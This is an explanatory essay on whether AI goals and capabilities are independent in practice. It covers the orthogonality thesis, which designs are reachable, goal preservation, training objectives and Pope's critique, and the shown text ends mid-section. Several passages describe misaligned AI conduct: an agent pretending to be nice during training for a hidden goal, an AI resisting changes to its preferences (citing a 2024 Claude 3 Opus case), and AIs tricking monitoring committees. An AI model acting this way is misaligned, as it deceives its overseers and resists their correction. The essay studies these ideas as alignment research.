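# Whether AI goals and capabilities are independent in practice, and how far the space of usable designs decides it

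## Goals, capabilities and the space of possible designs

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any degree of intelligence could in principle go together with almost any goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A very intelligent machine might care about human welfare, or only about the number of paperclips in the universe. Many arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous start from this thesis because, if it is true, a sufficiently intelligent machine would not have to be benevolent.

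Developers, however, have only a few methods, a limited budget and the data they can collect, and they keep only the systems that do something useful. A combination of goal and intelligence might therefore be logically possible and still never be built. This raises a second question, separate from Bostrom's, about how far goals and intelligence remain independent among the AI systems that people can actually build. People often answer one question with evidence about the other, partly because the key terms are vague.

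### Capability, goal and training objective

Capability is how well a system achieves outcomes across many tasks, whatever those outcomes are. This is close to Bostrom's definition of intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which deliberately leaves out what is worth wanting. His example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a future Tuesday, and who would therefore choose agony on a Tuesday over mild discomfort on a Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still plan flawlessly, and planning is what matters for predicting what an agent will do.

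Goals are harder to define. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) identify two properties that motivate most formal accounts. A goal controls behaviour rationally by directing the agent towards actions likely to achieve it. A goal also combines with knowledge, so the agent adapts its behaviour when it learns something new. Psychologists use this second property to test for goals. They train a rat to find water in a maze and then move the water. If the rat stops running to the old spot after very little retraining, they take that as evidence of a goal. If it keeps going there, it probably had only a habit.

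Both rats behave the same way until the water moves, so the definition of a goal has to cover unfamiliar situations. A goal is what a trained system in fact steers towards, including in situations unlike its training.

The training objective, by contrast, is the score or reward that the training process pushes up. Textbook reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, treats the agent's goal and the training objective as the same thing. As Abel and Ho explain, a reward function assigns a number to each experience, and by convention the agent's goal is to accumulate as much reward as it can, usually with later rewards counting for less. This is a good way to specify a task, but it does not establish what a system trained on the task has come to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) points out that developers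 directly control the objective that training uses but cannot directly specify an objective that the trained system develops for itself, because training selects systems by their outputs on the training data. A system that pursues exactly what the score measures would earn the same score as one that pursues something that happened to coincide with it throughout training.

Rewards are also limited in the goals they can express. Abel and Ho describe a 2021 theorem, by Abel and other colleagues, about environments with finitely many states. According to the theorem, in every such environment there are ways to sort the fixed rules for acting into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" that no reward can reproduce if it depends only on the most recent state. Some goals are therefore out of reach for that kind of training objective before any learning starts, though richer kinds of reward may express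 them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers make current general-purpose systems in stages. They start with a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and an algorithm that adjusts the strengths of the connections (the weights) when the network makes mistakes. In pretraining, the network processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model learns at this stage to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Fine-tuning then trains it further on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Developers also use two kinds of reinforcement learning: one rewards outputs that people prefer, and the other rewards correct answers to problems that can be checked, as in mathematics and coding. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a model fresh from pretraining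 has no particular goal, except perhaps to predict the next token. Its later goals are a messy mix of generalisations from the training data, the examples and rewards used in both kinds of reinforcement learning, the system prompt (instructions that accompany every request), the user's prompt and the environment. Developers influence the goals at several of these points but never set them directly in training.

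### The weak and the strong thesis

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. With a few exceptions, each point represents a logically possible agent. For example, a very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

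In a footnote, he says that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. He expects the difficulty to vary with the goal, since he thinks an AI whose only aim is to count grains of sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He therefore never held that all goals are equally likely to arise.

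In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on the technical explanation website Arbital that describes the field as of early 2017, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the claim. In the weak form, if a goal is tractable, an agent with that goal exists somewhere in the design space. The design space is the set of all possible AI designs, and a design includes the architecture, training method and data. In the strong form, having the goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it. The agent need not be twisted or inefficient, or have a blind spot that stops it from noticing how odd its goal is.

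Yudkowsky measures how hard a goal is to pursue by asking how well a person, or a superintelligent version of that person, could pursue it if aliens offered a fortune for it. An agent that simply wants the outcome should be able to do at least as well. This test excludes goals that nobody could pursue at any price, such as making the number of apples on a table even and odd at once. He also applies the thesis only to the design space as a whole, since particular architectures can exclude particular goals. AIXI-tl, for example, is a theoretical agent whose formula refers only to its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, so there is no easy way to make it care about the number of diamonds in the world.

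The phrase "no extra difficulty" can be read more or less strictly. In the comments under the Arbital article, Yudkowsky proposed counting the thesis as true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as efficient a thinker as any other agent with equivalent resources. Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, had assumed a stricter test, in which the loss of efficiency shrinks towards zero as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was much too high even if the test required only 50% efficiency, although he would at least call that version "very likely". The choice of threshold matters in practice because a small handicap may have little effect, while a 50% handicap would have a much larger one. Christiano sketched a race between two projects whose productivity varies at random by a factor of about two, and estimated that a project with a 5% handicap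 would still have about a 48% chance of being ahead.

Code length gives a way to write the strong form down. Let $L$ stand for the length of the shortest program that does a given job. Then the strong form amounts roughly to

$$L(\text{agent}) \approx L(\text{intelligence}) + L(\text{goal}) + c$$

where $c$ is a constant, the same for every pairing, that covers the cost of joining the parts. The weak form puts no limit on length at all: an agent with an absurdly long program would satisfy it. The formula fails if some pairings come at a discount, say because the goal reuses concepts that the intelligent part already contains, or at a surcharge, because the goal needs special machinery to keep it in place. Critics who doubt that minds divide into an intelligence part and a goal part expect failures of this kind.

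The formula also links difficulty to frequency. Imagine a blind search that comes across any given program of $L$ bits with a probability proportional to $2^{-L}$. Lengths add, so probabilities multiply:

$$P(\text{agent}) \propto 2^{-L(\text{intelligence})} \times 2^{-L(\text{goal})}$$

In such a search, a goal that takes ten more bits to specify turns up about a thousand times less often. This ratio is the same for weak and strong agents, so knowing an agent's intelligence would not help predict its goal. Actual training is not a search of this kind, and whether it behaves like one depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning process to prefer some solutions among the many that fit its training data.

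### What "independent" can mean

That last result shows much more than possibility, but the word "independent" often obscures the difference because it has several meanings. It can mean that every combination of goal and capability is possible. It can mean that goals and capabilities are uncorrelated among the systems people build, so an observer can't infer anything about a system's goal from how capable it is. Or it can mean that a developer can change one while holding the other fixed, as when a programmer reverses the scoring rule in a chess program and the program then plays to lose, with some skill.

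One of these claims can easily be true without the others. Height and weight are correlated, even though some tall people are light and some short people are heavy. If each training run set the system's goal more or less at random, goals and capabilities would be uncorrelated, but no developer could choose a goal. If developers had perfect control, they might all give their strongest systems the same goal and experiment with odd goals only in toy systems. Goals and capabilities would then be strongly correlated, even though no technical limit had forced developers to make those choices.

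Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of goals and capabilities are possible. He does not try to show how common each combination would be among actual agents. The thesis's name suggests more than this, because many people who know some statistics read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated". His picture of two axes along which agents "freely vary" also looks much like a scatter plot with no trend.

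Recent papers paraphrase the thesis with different strengths. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims only that a system's being very intelligent does not guarantee that it has any particular final goal. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) also keeps to possibility, calling intelligence and goals "logically independent". *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) calls intelligence and final goals "largely independent", which could mean either that they can vary separately or that they tend to. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) gives the strongest reading. It treats the thesis as the assumption of "an absolute separation" between intelligence and values, and considers paperclip scenarios highly unrealistic because they rest on that assumption. It argues that intelligence evolved in the service of values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs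 to survive and flourish. This is a decent reason to expect a correlation among evolved creatures, but it does not weaken the claim about possibility, and the same passage introduces the thesis as a claim about what an agent could do "in theory".

People who expect unfriendly AI can also slide from what is possible to what is likely. Even if unfriendly goals are compatible with high intelligence, and friendly goals are a tiny part of an enormous space of goals, it doesn't follow that an advanced AI will almost certainly be unfriendly. That would also require building an AI to resemble drawing a goal at random from that space, which no argument about possibility can show. Bostrom himself lists the competence of designers as one basis for predicting what a superintelligence would pursue. If they can engineer its goal system, observers can predict its goal from knowing who the designers are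 and what they want. Claims about possible goals do support a more modest conclusion. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that if most possible goals would lead an agent to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident before deployment that their own agent will be an exception.

### Possible, useful and reachable designs

Any claim about the correlation between goals and capabilities depends on which systems are counted. The widest set contains every possible design. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that a designer faces at least a billion yes-or-no choices, which gives at least $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ different designs. Each design is another chance for a claim that some design has a given property to be true, and for a claim that every design has it to be false. This favours the weak form of the thesis, but it equally favours the existence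 of a mind with almost any other unusual property.

Some designs in that set are useful, meaning capable enough to be worth building, but most presumably do nothing of interest. The reachable designs are the useful ones that people, or AI systems working for them, can find and afford with realistic methods. This smaller set changes with money and technique. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, assembling the resources to develop a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets much poorer groups build capable systems, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier because the stronger model must already exist.

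Suppose, very generously, that people and their machines could one day try out $10^{30}$ designs, which is about $2^{100}$. That would cover about one part in $2^{999{,}999{,}900}$ of the space just described. The number of possible designs may make it likely that some kinds of design exist in that space, but we can infer almost nothing from it about the sample that anyone will ever see.

The following figures are invented for illustration. They count designs by capability and goal, first among some possible designs and then among the reachable ones.

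| Capability | Goal | Possible designs | Reachable designs |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Moderate | What its users intend | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Moderate | Something else | 1,000,000 | 40 |
| High | What its users intend | 1,000,000 | 45 |
| High | Something else | 1,000,000 | 5 |

In this example, every combination of goal and capability is both possible and reachable. Among the possible designs, half of the systems at each level of capability have the intended goal, so the correlation is zero. Among the reachable designs, the share is 20% at moderate capability and 90% at high capability, and the correlation is about 0.7. Someone who knew only that a system was reachable would give it a 55% chance of having the intended goal. Learning that it was also highly capable would raise that to 90%. These figures don't contradict Bostrom, whose claim is about which combinations are possible.

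If the goals in the last column were swapped, the most capable reachable systems would mostly be the ones with unintended goals, and the correlation would be the same size. A failure of independence is therefore not necessarily good news. Arbital reports, with some caution about the wording, that Christiano thought there was a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems, and that human-friendly goals may not be among them. The table shows that five highly capable designs have the wrong goal, but not whether a developer could correct one of them without damaging its skills.

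### Three claims about what people can build

The Arbital article restates the dispute in terms of feasible development methods. The passage is in a draft part of the page, marked off as a comment, so it is best read as a set of useful working definitions.

Implementation dependence is the claim that humanly accessible methods are varied enough to yield both aligned AI, whose goals agree with human values, and misaligned AI. Value loadability is the claim that at least one feasible method lets its users choose the goal freely. Pragmatic inevitability is the claim that almost all feasible methods lead to one particular goal, whatever the developers intended. Examples include the forecast that any advanced AI will end up caring only about its own survival and the forecast that any advanced AI will come to value all sapient life.

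Implementation dependence is by far the easiest to satisfy. It would be enough to have two methods that each produce a single fixed goal, one aligned and one not. Value loadability requires control over which goal a system has, and it implies implementation dependence if somebody can also specify an aligned goal to load. Arbital treats implementation dependence as the negation of pragmatic inevitability. Strictly, the two can both hold, because the "almost all" in pragmatic inevitability allows for a rare method that produces a different goal. If 99 methods in 100 led to the same misaligned goal and the last led to an aligned one, both definitions would be satisfied, and developers would have good reason to look for the last method.

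Pragmatic inevitability is also hard to describe in terms of correlation. If nearly every system that people could build had the same goal, goals would hardly vary, so there would be hardly any correlation with capability to find. An observer who found no correlation might report that goals and capabilities were independent, even though developers had no say over goals.

Someone who thinks goals and capabilities are partly independent in practice therefore accepts implementation dependence and rejects pragmatic inevitability. They think feasible methods lead to more than one kind of goal and the outcome depends on what developers do, even if some pairings of goal and capability are much easier to reach than others. This view is compatible with value loadability being either true or false. There could be one method that allows a free choice of goal while most methods tie goals and skills together,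 or every feasible method could allow some choice of goal but not a free one.

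## The case that almost any goal can accompany high capability

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis are mostly responding to the intuition that a really intelligent machine would notice that making paperclips is pointless and do something more worthwhile. Some of their arguments show only that a capable paperclip maximiser is possible in principle. Others, if they work, apply to machines that somebody might have a reason to build.

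### The number of possible minds

Yudkowsky's simplest argument is based on the number of possible minds. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General* (2008), he complains that people ask what AIs will be like as if AIs were one kind of thing, when two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia. He then counts the minds that a trillion bits can specify. Each is another chance for a claim about "some mind" to be true. Arbital has a version for minds specified by a million bits, which gives $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ chances, a number with 301,030 digits.

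Suppose that a fraction $p$ of these $N = 2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ minds has some property P, so that $Np$ minds have it. If $p = 2^{-900{,}000}$, then $2^{100{,}000}$ minds have P, but someone who drew minds at random would almost certainly never find one. If something rules P out, then $p = 0$ and no mind has it, however large $N$ is. So we can't infer from the size of $N$ that a property is common, and we can infer that some mind has it only if nothing rules it out.

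The size argument may prove too much. Arbital itself raises the case of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5, which have as many chances to exist as minds that want paperclips. Such minds may exist, but we would still expect them to be weak, complicated to specify, or unlikely to turn up in the real world. Someone who finds the desire for paperclips equally bizarre could expect the same of paperclip maximisers. Yudkowsky accepts this and concludes that, for someone who doubts the thesis, the size argument supports at best an "ultraweak" version of it.

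Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, a comment on the Arbital article, illustrated the point with circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An agent with these preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with what it started with, but less money. We therefore wouldn't expect it to become very powerful, however many possible minds there are. He compared arguing from the number of possible minds to claiming that some integer has two distinct prime factorizations "because there are so many integers". There are infinitely many integers, but none has two distinct prime factorizations. Geraschenko thought similar theorems might well restrict the goals of very capable minds.

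Yudkowsky replied that the size argument "doesn't finish the story". He uses it to stop people thinking of AI as a strange new species and wondering what it wants. He relies on later arguments for the rest of his case, and those give no support to circular preferences. He also saw little harm in leaving such preferences out, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximiser should both still be possible. Geraschenko had anticipated this move, arguing that if defenders drop every goal that turns out to be incompatible with intelligence, the thesis becomes the tautology that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have. The interesting work is then to find out which goals those are, and counting minds doesn't help with that.

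An idea from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gives a better reason to treat a desire for paperclips differently from a mistake in arithmetic. Hume noticed that facts alone never seem to settle what anyone ought to do. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker claim that an agent can learn ordinary facts without consulting any view about what is good. A mistake in arithmetic will make a machine order the wrong amount of wire whatever it wants. But to pursue paperclips, a machine has to answer only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce, and wanting paperclips doesn't make its answers less accurate.

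Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them. An agent might still be a superb planner but lack the faculty needed to understand those facts. This answers the philosophical objection by describing another possible mind, but it leaves open whether anyone's methods would produce such a planner.

### The same plans serve almost any goal

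Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a stronger argument on the *Orthogonality* page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They imagine a competent person who has to sell lots of titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would keep working out how to make more cubes even if the work was boring. Yudkowsky and Soares then argue that whatever machinery does these calculations could, in another mind, steer action directly. Such a mind could predict human moral judgments extremely well and ace a written ethics exam, but its actions would still depend only on what leads to the most cubes.

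Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent paperclip maximiser would study physics for as long as physics was useful for producing paperclips. This answers the objection that a mind with such a narrow interest would neglect electromagnetism, say, and fall behind a rival with real curiosity. Anyone who makes this objection has described a better way to produce paperclips, and the maximiser would know it too. It could also pretend to be nice for as long as that was useful. Final goals can therefore differ enormously while the intermediate steps stay much the same.

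If this argument is right, it applies to useful designs as well as merely possible ones. A system that chooses actions by working out their consequences could have a very odd goal and still be excellent at research or engineering. But the argument depends on how the system works, and Yudkowsky claims it only for "at least some agent architectures". A system built largely out of habits might do good research because its training made research rewarding in itself, and removing that curiosity could also remove some of the skill.

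Elsewhere in the comments on Arbital, Geraschenko objected that the argument from what people could do for pay concerns how hard different goals are to accomplish, not how hard they are to hold. The person with the cubes holds an ordinary human goal. Under Yudkowsky's definition of the strong form, it would count against the thesis if an agent had special trouble staying committed to paperclips, so he needs some reason to think that a goal, once present, would last.

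### Why an agent would keep its goal

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what it does, so he expects that he would commit murders if he took it. He doesn't want murders, so he refuses. Yudkowsky argues that a paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to start caring about sapient life, because it would then make fewer paperclips.

The reasoning depends on which goal does the judging. Let $u$ be the agent's present goal, written as a score for outcomes, and let $v$ be a goal it could adopt instead. Let $W_u$ and $W_v$ be the outcomes that its future self would bring about under each. Gandhi compares

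$$\mathbb{E}[u(W_u)] \quad \text{with} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(W_v)]$$

and the first is normally larger, because an equally skilled successor will do better by $u$ when it is trying to. An agent that compared $\mathbb{E}[u(W_u)]$ with $\mathbb{E}[v(W_v)]$ would behave quite differently. It would welcome any pill that made it easy to please. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, take that danger seriously: a highly intelligent system might swap its goals for more easily achievable ones and so escape the control its designers meant those goals to provide. Goal preservation is thus a consequence of one way of evaluating the future, and intelligence alone doesn't guarantee it.

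Yudkowsky thinks beliefs are less stable than goals once an agent has sensors. A sceptic could reuse the 2 + 2 = 5 argument to suggest they are equally stable, since someone who believes the sky is green won't want to become a person who believes it is blue, which they now think is false. But an agent that thinks the sky is very probably green has a reason to look up and let what it sees change its mind. A paperclip maximiser has no corresponding reason to let an observation change its desire for paperclips, because it wouldn't expect that policy to lead to more of them.

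Bostrom lists situations in which an agent would deliberately change its final goals. It might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would agree to deals with it. It might want to satisfy or frustrate other agents' preferences about its goals. It might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of agent that compassion motivates. Or part of its goal might take up so much storage, and matter so rarely, that it would do better to delete that part. Agents would still generally tend to keep their final goals, but the exception for deals could matter a lot in a world with many powerful agents.

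Even an AI that wants to keep its goals may not be able to. The legal scholar Peter Salib, discussing his post *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, points out that an AI that improves itself risks producing a successor with different goals. The successor wouldn't want to change back, because it would be protecting its own goals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a good deal of such change, but in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder* they predict that an AI that modifies itself for long enough will probably reach a point where its core preferences hardly change. They see no reason for it to consider those preferences defective just because humans dislike the result. In *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they add that an AI that doesn't care about human welfare probably doesn't care about caring about it either.

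This argument applies to useful systems if they plan ahead, understand what a change to themselves would do, and have some influence over whether it happens. During training, an outside algorithm changes the weights, and a system that can't foresee those changes can't resist them. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite one real case, a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 3 Opus resisted having its preferences modified. They treat this as something that well-informed people had predicted in the 2000s. But even perfect goal preservation wouldn't explain where a goal came from. It would make existing goals harder to change, whether they were good or unintended.

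### Agents specified in full

For some agents nobody needs to argue by analogy, because researchers can write them down. In its simplest form, an agent of this kind picks the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{o} P(o \mid \pi)\, U(o)$$

where $\pi$ is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), $P(o \mid \pi)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent follows that policy, and $U$ is the utility function, which scores outcomes. Someone who wants paperclips puts the number of paperclips in for $U$. Someone who wants happy people puts in something else and leaves the rest alone. Any claim that all possible minds must end up caring about a particular thing is false of these agents, though some related formulas, such as AIXI-tl, allow only goals about the agent's own inputs.

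The formula requires evaluating every policy, so such an agent needs enormous computing power. Yudkowsky describes agents of this class as larger than their environments. The simplest ones also can't modify themselves, so someone could argue that the conclusion fails for agents that can reflect on themselves. Research on "tiling agents", which keep their preferences stable as they reason about their own design and that of their successors, is meant to answer this objection. By early 2017 researchers had specified fully reflective agents whose utility function could be freely chosen. Their computing time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the propositions they considered. If the time grows as $2^{2^n}$ for propositions of size $n$, going from $n = 5$ to $n = 10$ increases the number of steps from about four billion to about $10^{308}$.

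Yudkowsky argues from this that anyone who says all AIs will end up valuing sapient life must also claim that people can make these procedures efficient for agents that protect sapient life but not for agents that make paperclips. He knows of no reason to believe this, and neither the formula nor the tiling work suggests one.

That seems to me a good argument against the view that intelligence as such leads to benevolence. It is much weaker evidence about systems people can build, because nobody makes a language model by starting from one of these formulas and speeding it up. Geraschenko objected that the result holds only for a space of minds broader than the one people care about. Christiano thinks unbounded agents are probably orthogonal, but noted that this doesn't bear on efficiency. The specifications firmly establish a claim about possible designs, so a doubter has to explain why the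 practical cases should be different, and may be able to.

### Armstrong on agents that humans could build

Stuart Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the most sustained attempt to close this distance. Armstrong concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally, and he makes two exceptions. The first is goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient or wanting to impress people who want it to be. The second is goals so complicated that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe or twenty years to consult. His restricted thesis is that, apart from these, "high-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals".

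Armstrong begins with theoretical agents. Any measurable goal can be turned into a reward signal, and AIXI, an idealised reward maximiser that no computer could run, will pursue whatever reward it gets. He then imagines asking such an agent, with unlimited intelligence and a goal G, to design an agent that could actually be built. It would design the most effective real-world agent for achieving G. Anyone who denies that a highly capable agent with goal G could exist must say that this designer would fail. They must also say that a human society with a million years and vast resources would fail to design one, and that a society strongly motivated to achieve G could not do so itself.

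These are strong claims, as Armstrong says, but the last one is less damaging than it looks. A society can work hard towards G because somebody has threatened it or offered it a reward. This shows that high capability can serve G, which is the same point as the titanium cubes argument. Armstrong can reply that he counts an agent as having a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions, whatever goes on inside it. By that definition, the society would have G as a goal, at least for as long as the incentive lasted.

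His second step turns to human-level AI that people could build. For a design with a separate utility function, the result is trivial, since one can replace the function. Armstrong admits that neural networks, evolved programs and humans don't work like this, so he offers other routes:

- If people can build human-level AI, he thinks they can probably copy the goals of any human who ever lived, most directly by emulating that person's brain. Saints, serial killers and "instinctive accountants" already cover a lot of ground, and selective reinforcement could push the copies further.
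- A system could contain a worker that cares above all about its own survival, and a simple monitor that punishes or erases it unless it serves G. The worker's instrumental goal then becomes the goal of the whole.
- Developers could add random noise and then restore the lost skill by further selection, or combine two agents with different goals into one that negotiates between them.

He also suggests changing goals directly, by taking a charity worker's devotion to saving distant lives and replacing the lives with paperclips. He rightly calls this suggestion more speculative.

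The third step concerns superintelligent AI, where Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. Under incompleteness, no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Under convergence, all such superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals, which is close to what Arbital calls pragmatic inevitability. Armstrong argues against convergence that designers with other goals would try hard to prevent it, and so would any AI that was improving itself. Even if they failed, accidents and faulty implementation might just as well make the resulting goals more varied as limit them to a small set.

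I find this argument persuasive against convergence on morality, but less so against convergence in general, because designers can prevent convergence only if some available method does so. If every affordable training method tended to produce the same few goals, designers could know this and still be unable to prevent it. Armstrong himself says the argument works less well against incompleteness.

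His most interesting argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If the Oracle is connected to a human-level AI with goal G, the AI can ask what each of its options would lead to and pick the one that best achieves G, so the combined system is a superintelligence with goal G. To reject this argument, one has to deny that anyone could build an Oracle, deny that anyone could give the human-level AI the goal, or doubt that the AI would think of the right options to ask about. If a good Oracle were within reach, the argument would apply directly to reachable designs, without requiring anyone to change the goals of a trained superintelligence.

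Armstrong also suggests having a committee of human-level AIs check a superintelligence's actions on behalf of G. He concedes that this would fail against an AI that could trick or seduce any such committee. He also suggests running a copy of a benevolent AI for one day, promising it a large reward for serving G, then switching it off and starting again with a new copy. He says that whether this would work depends on the details.

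In the abstract of the online draft of *General purpose intelligence*, Armstrong wrote that if humans can build human-level AI, "we can build them with any goal". In the published abstract, he refers instead to an extremely broad spectrum of goals. He writes there that his results cannot "prove" the restricted thesis for agents people could build, though he thinks they make it more likely. For those agents he defends a weaker claim, that high intelligence constrains their possible final goals extremely little. He also expects that a specific team will build the first AIs using specific methods, and will probably aim at a narrow part of the space of goals. For designers, the thesis is therefore mainly a warning that they can't rely on intelligence to supply good goals.

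### From possible goals to trained ones

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* accuses defenders of the thesis of forgetting how modest this conclusion is and treating what is possible as likely. Yudkowsky and Soares don't make this mistake on their *Orthogonality* page, whether or not others do. They write that the thesis doesn't show how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular objective, and that any method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They support their claim about real systems with a separate argument, from the book's fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For".

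The argument's main premise is that many different goals fit good performance in training. *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was ...* gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might like moving its arm in smooth patterns, getting approving looks, or seeing bright colours. Most likely, it would have a mixture of preferences. All of these would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour once the AI became much smarter or could choose its own surroundings.

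The same could happen with helpfulness. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* argues that the training data for language models don't clearly distinguish doing what is helpful from doing what makes people say you are being helpful. It also argues that when several goals fit the data, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights step by step to improve its score) tends to pick up whatever mechanism most easily produces better behaviour right away. The paper compares this to evolution, which gave squirrels an urge to hoard nuts because that was much easier than giving them an understanding of winter and a plan for having descendants.

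Humans are their other example. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but few people queue to donate to sperm and egg banks. In an informal online poll, Yudkowsky and Soares asked whether people would pay a dollar to have one of their chromosomes appear in each of a million children, the genetic equivalent of about 21,739 offspring. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9% said no. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against taking this too seriously, since the sample wasn't representative and the offer came from "a shady superbeing".

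The premise that many goals fit is weaker than the conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares draw from it. Even if a hundred goals would all score highly in training, training might still reliably produce the intended one, or one of several that are good enough. To expect strange goals, one also has to believe that gradient descent tends to produce them. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the only preferences it makes disproportionately easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended, but counting the goals that fit can't establish that without some account of which ones training is more likely to produce. The earlier argument about instrumental strategies does add to the goals that fit, because a system that understood it was in training could behave well for the sake of almost any long-term goal, just as the paperclip maximiser would pretend to be nice.

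Yudkowsky and Soares accept that current AIs are helpful to most users most of the time. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they argue that a deeply helpful AI and one with stranger drives would both behave this way in typical cases, so unusual cases are needed to tell them apart. They think the evidence from those cases favours strange drives. They also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to superintelligence, since a new breakthrough could produce AIs very unlike current ones.

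## The case that buildable AI systems occupy a small region

In a podcast interview, Yudkowsky described the space of minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom from AI at about 5%, called this picture "extremely misleading" in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He thinks the powerful minds that people could build in the near future lie close together and fairly close to human minds, even if stranger minds are possible.

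### Thin manifolds

Pope starts with the fact that data with many dimensions can lie on a shape with far fewer. A greyscale photograph of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values, so it is one point in a space with 10,000 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. If a camera photographs a teapot on a rotating turntable, the teapot's angle alone fixes all 10,000 values, so the photographs lie along a closed curve. This curve is a simple manifold, a shape that looks flat from close up, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. A manifold's intrinsic dimension is the number of values needed to locate a point on it, which is one for the teapot photographs, or two if the camera can also move up and down.

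A manifold fills very little of the space around it. If points can stray from a $d$-dimensional manifold by about $\varepsilon$ in each of the other directions, the share of a $D$-dimensional unit cube that they occupy is very roughly

$$\varepsilon^{D-d}$$

With $D = 100$, $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the share is $10^{-90}$. Pope thinks powerful minds cluster in this way, and pictures them as a sparse hairball with wide gaps between its thin strands. He concludes that the size of mind space is a bad guide to how different two actual minds will be.

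That much seems right, but points on a low-dimensional manifold can still be far apart. The photographs of the teapot's front and back lie on the same one-dimensional curve, yet they may differ in thousands of pixels. Low intrinsic dimension limits the number of ways minds can vary, but not how much they vary in each. Forty yes-or-no differences would allow about a trillion kinds of mind, and one dimension would be enough to separate minds that want people to flourish from minds that want them gone. So Pope needs other premises to show that near-future minds will be similar to each other, and still others to show that they will be similar to us.

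### Few learning processes and similar data

One of these premises is that very few learning processes can produce powerful minds in real-world conditions. Researchers have tried many alternatives to the current approach, mostly without much success, and Pope points out that the approach that worked resembles the brain. In his account, brains and language models both learn a model of their environment mostly through self-supervised prediction, in which they predict parts of their own input, such as the next word, without anyone supplying the answers. A relatively small amount of reinforcement learning then directs this knowledge towards something useful. Most of the researchers wanted a process that did well at language and weren't trying to copy the brain, so Pope thinks evolution and engineering found very similar solutions independently.

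Pope adds that developers have few sources of data. They mostly use human text, and most of that comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which they filter and supplement. This should make AI systems more like humans than a shared learning process would by itself. He also expects data to explain more of the differences between systems than the architecture or the optimiser does, since learning processes are much simpler than data. He accepts the odd consequence that humans should be spread quite widely through the region of future minds, because their lives give them such varied training data.

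### Joining networks and training them in few dimensions

Pope thinks little is left to vary once developers have fixed the learning process and the data. He cites two studies of trained networks.

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, started from a practical nuisance. Part of a network, the encoder, turns each input into a list of numbers (its representation), and another part, the decoder, uses that list to do a task. If someone trains the same network twice from different random starting weights, the two encoders produce incompatible numbers, and the decoder from one run fails with the encoder from the other. But the second set of representations often looks like a rotated copy of the first, with the angles between items almost unchanged. Moschella and colleagues therefore picked a fixed set of examples, which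 they call anchors, and described every other input by its similarity to each anchor:

$$r_x = \big(\cos(e_x, e_{a_1}),\ \cos(e_x, e_{a_2}),\ \dots\big)$$

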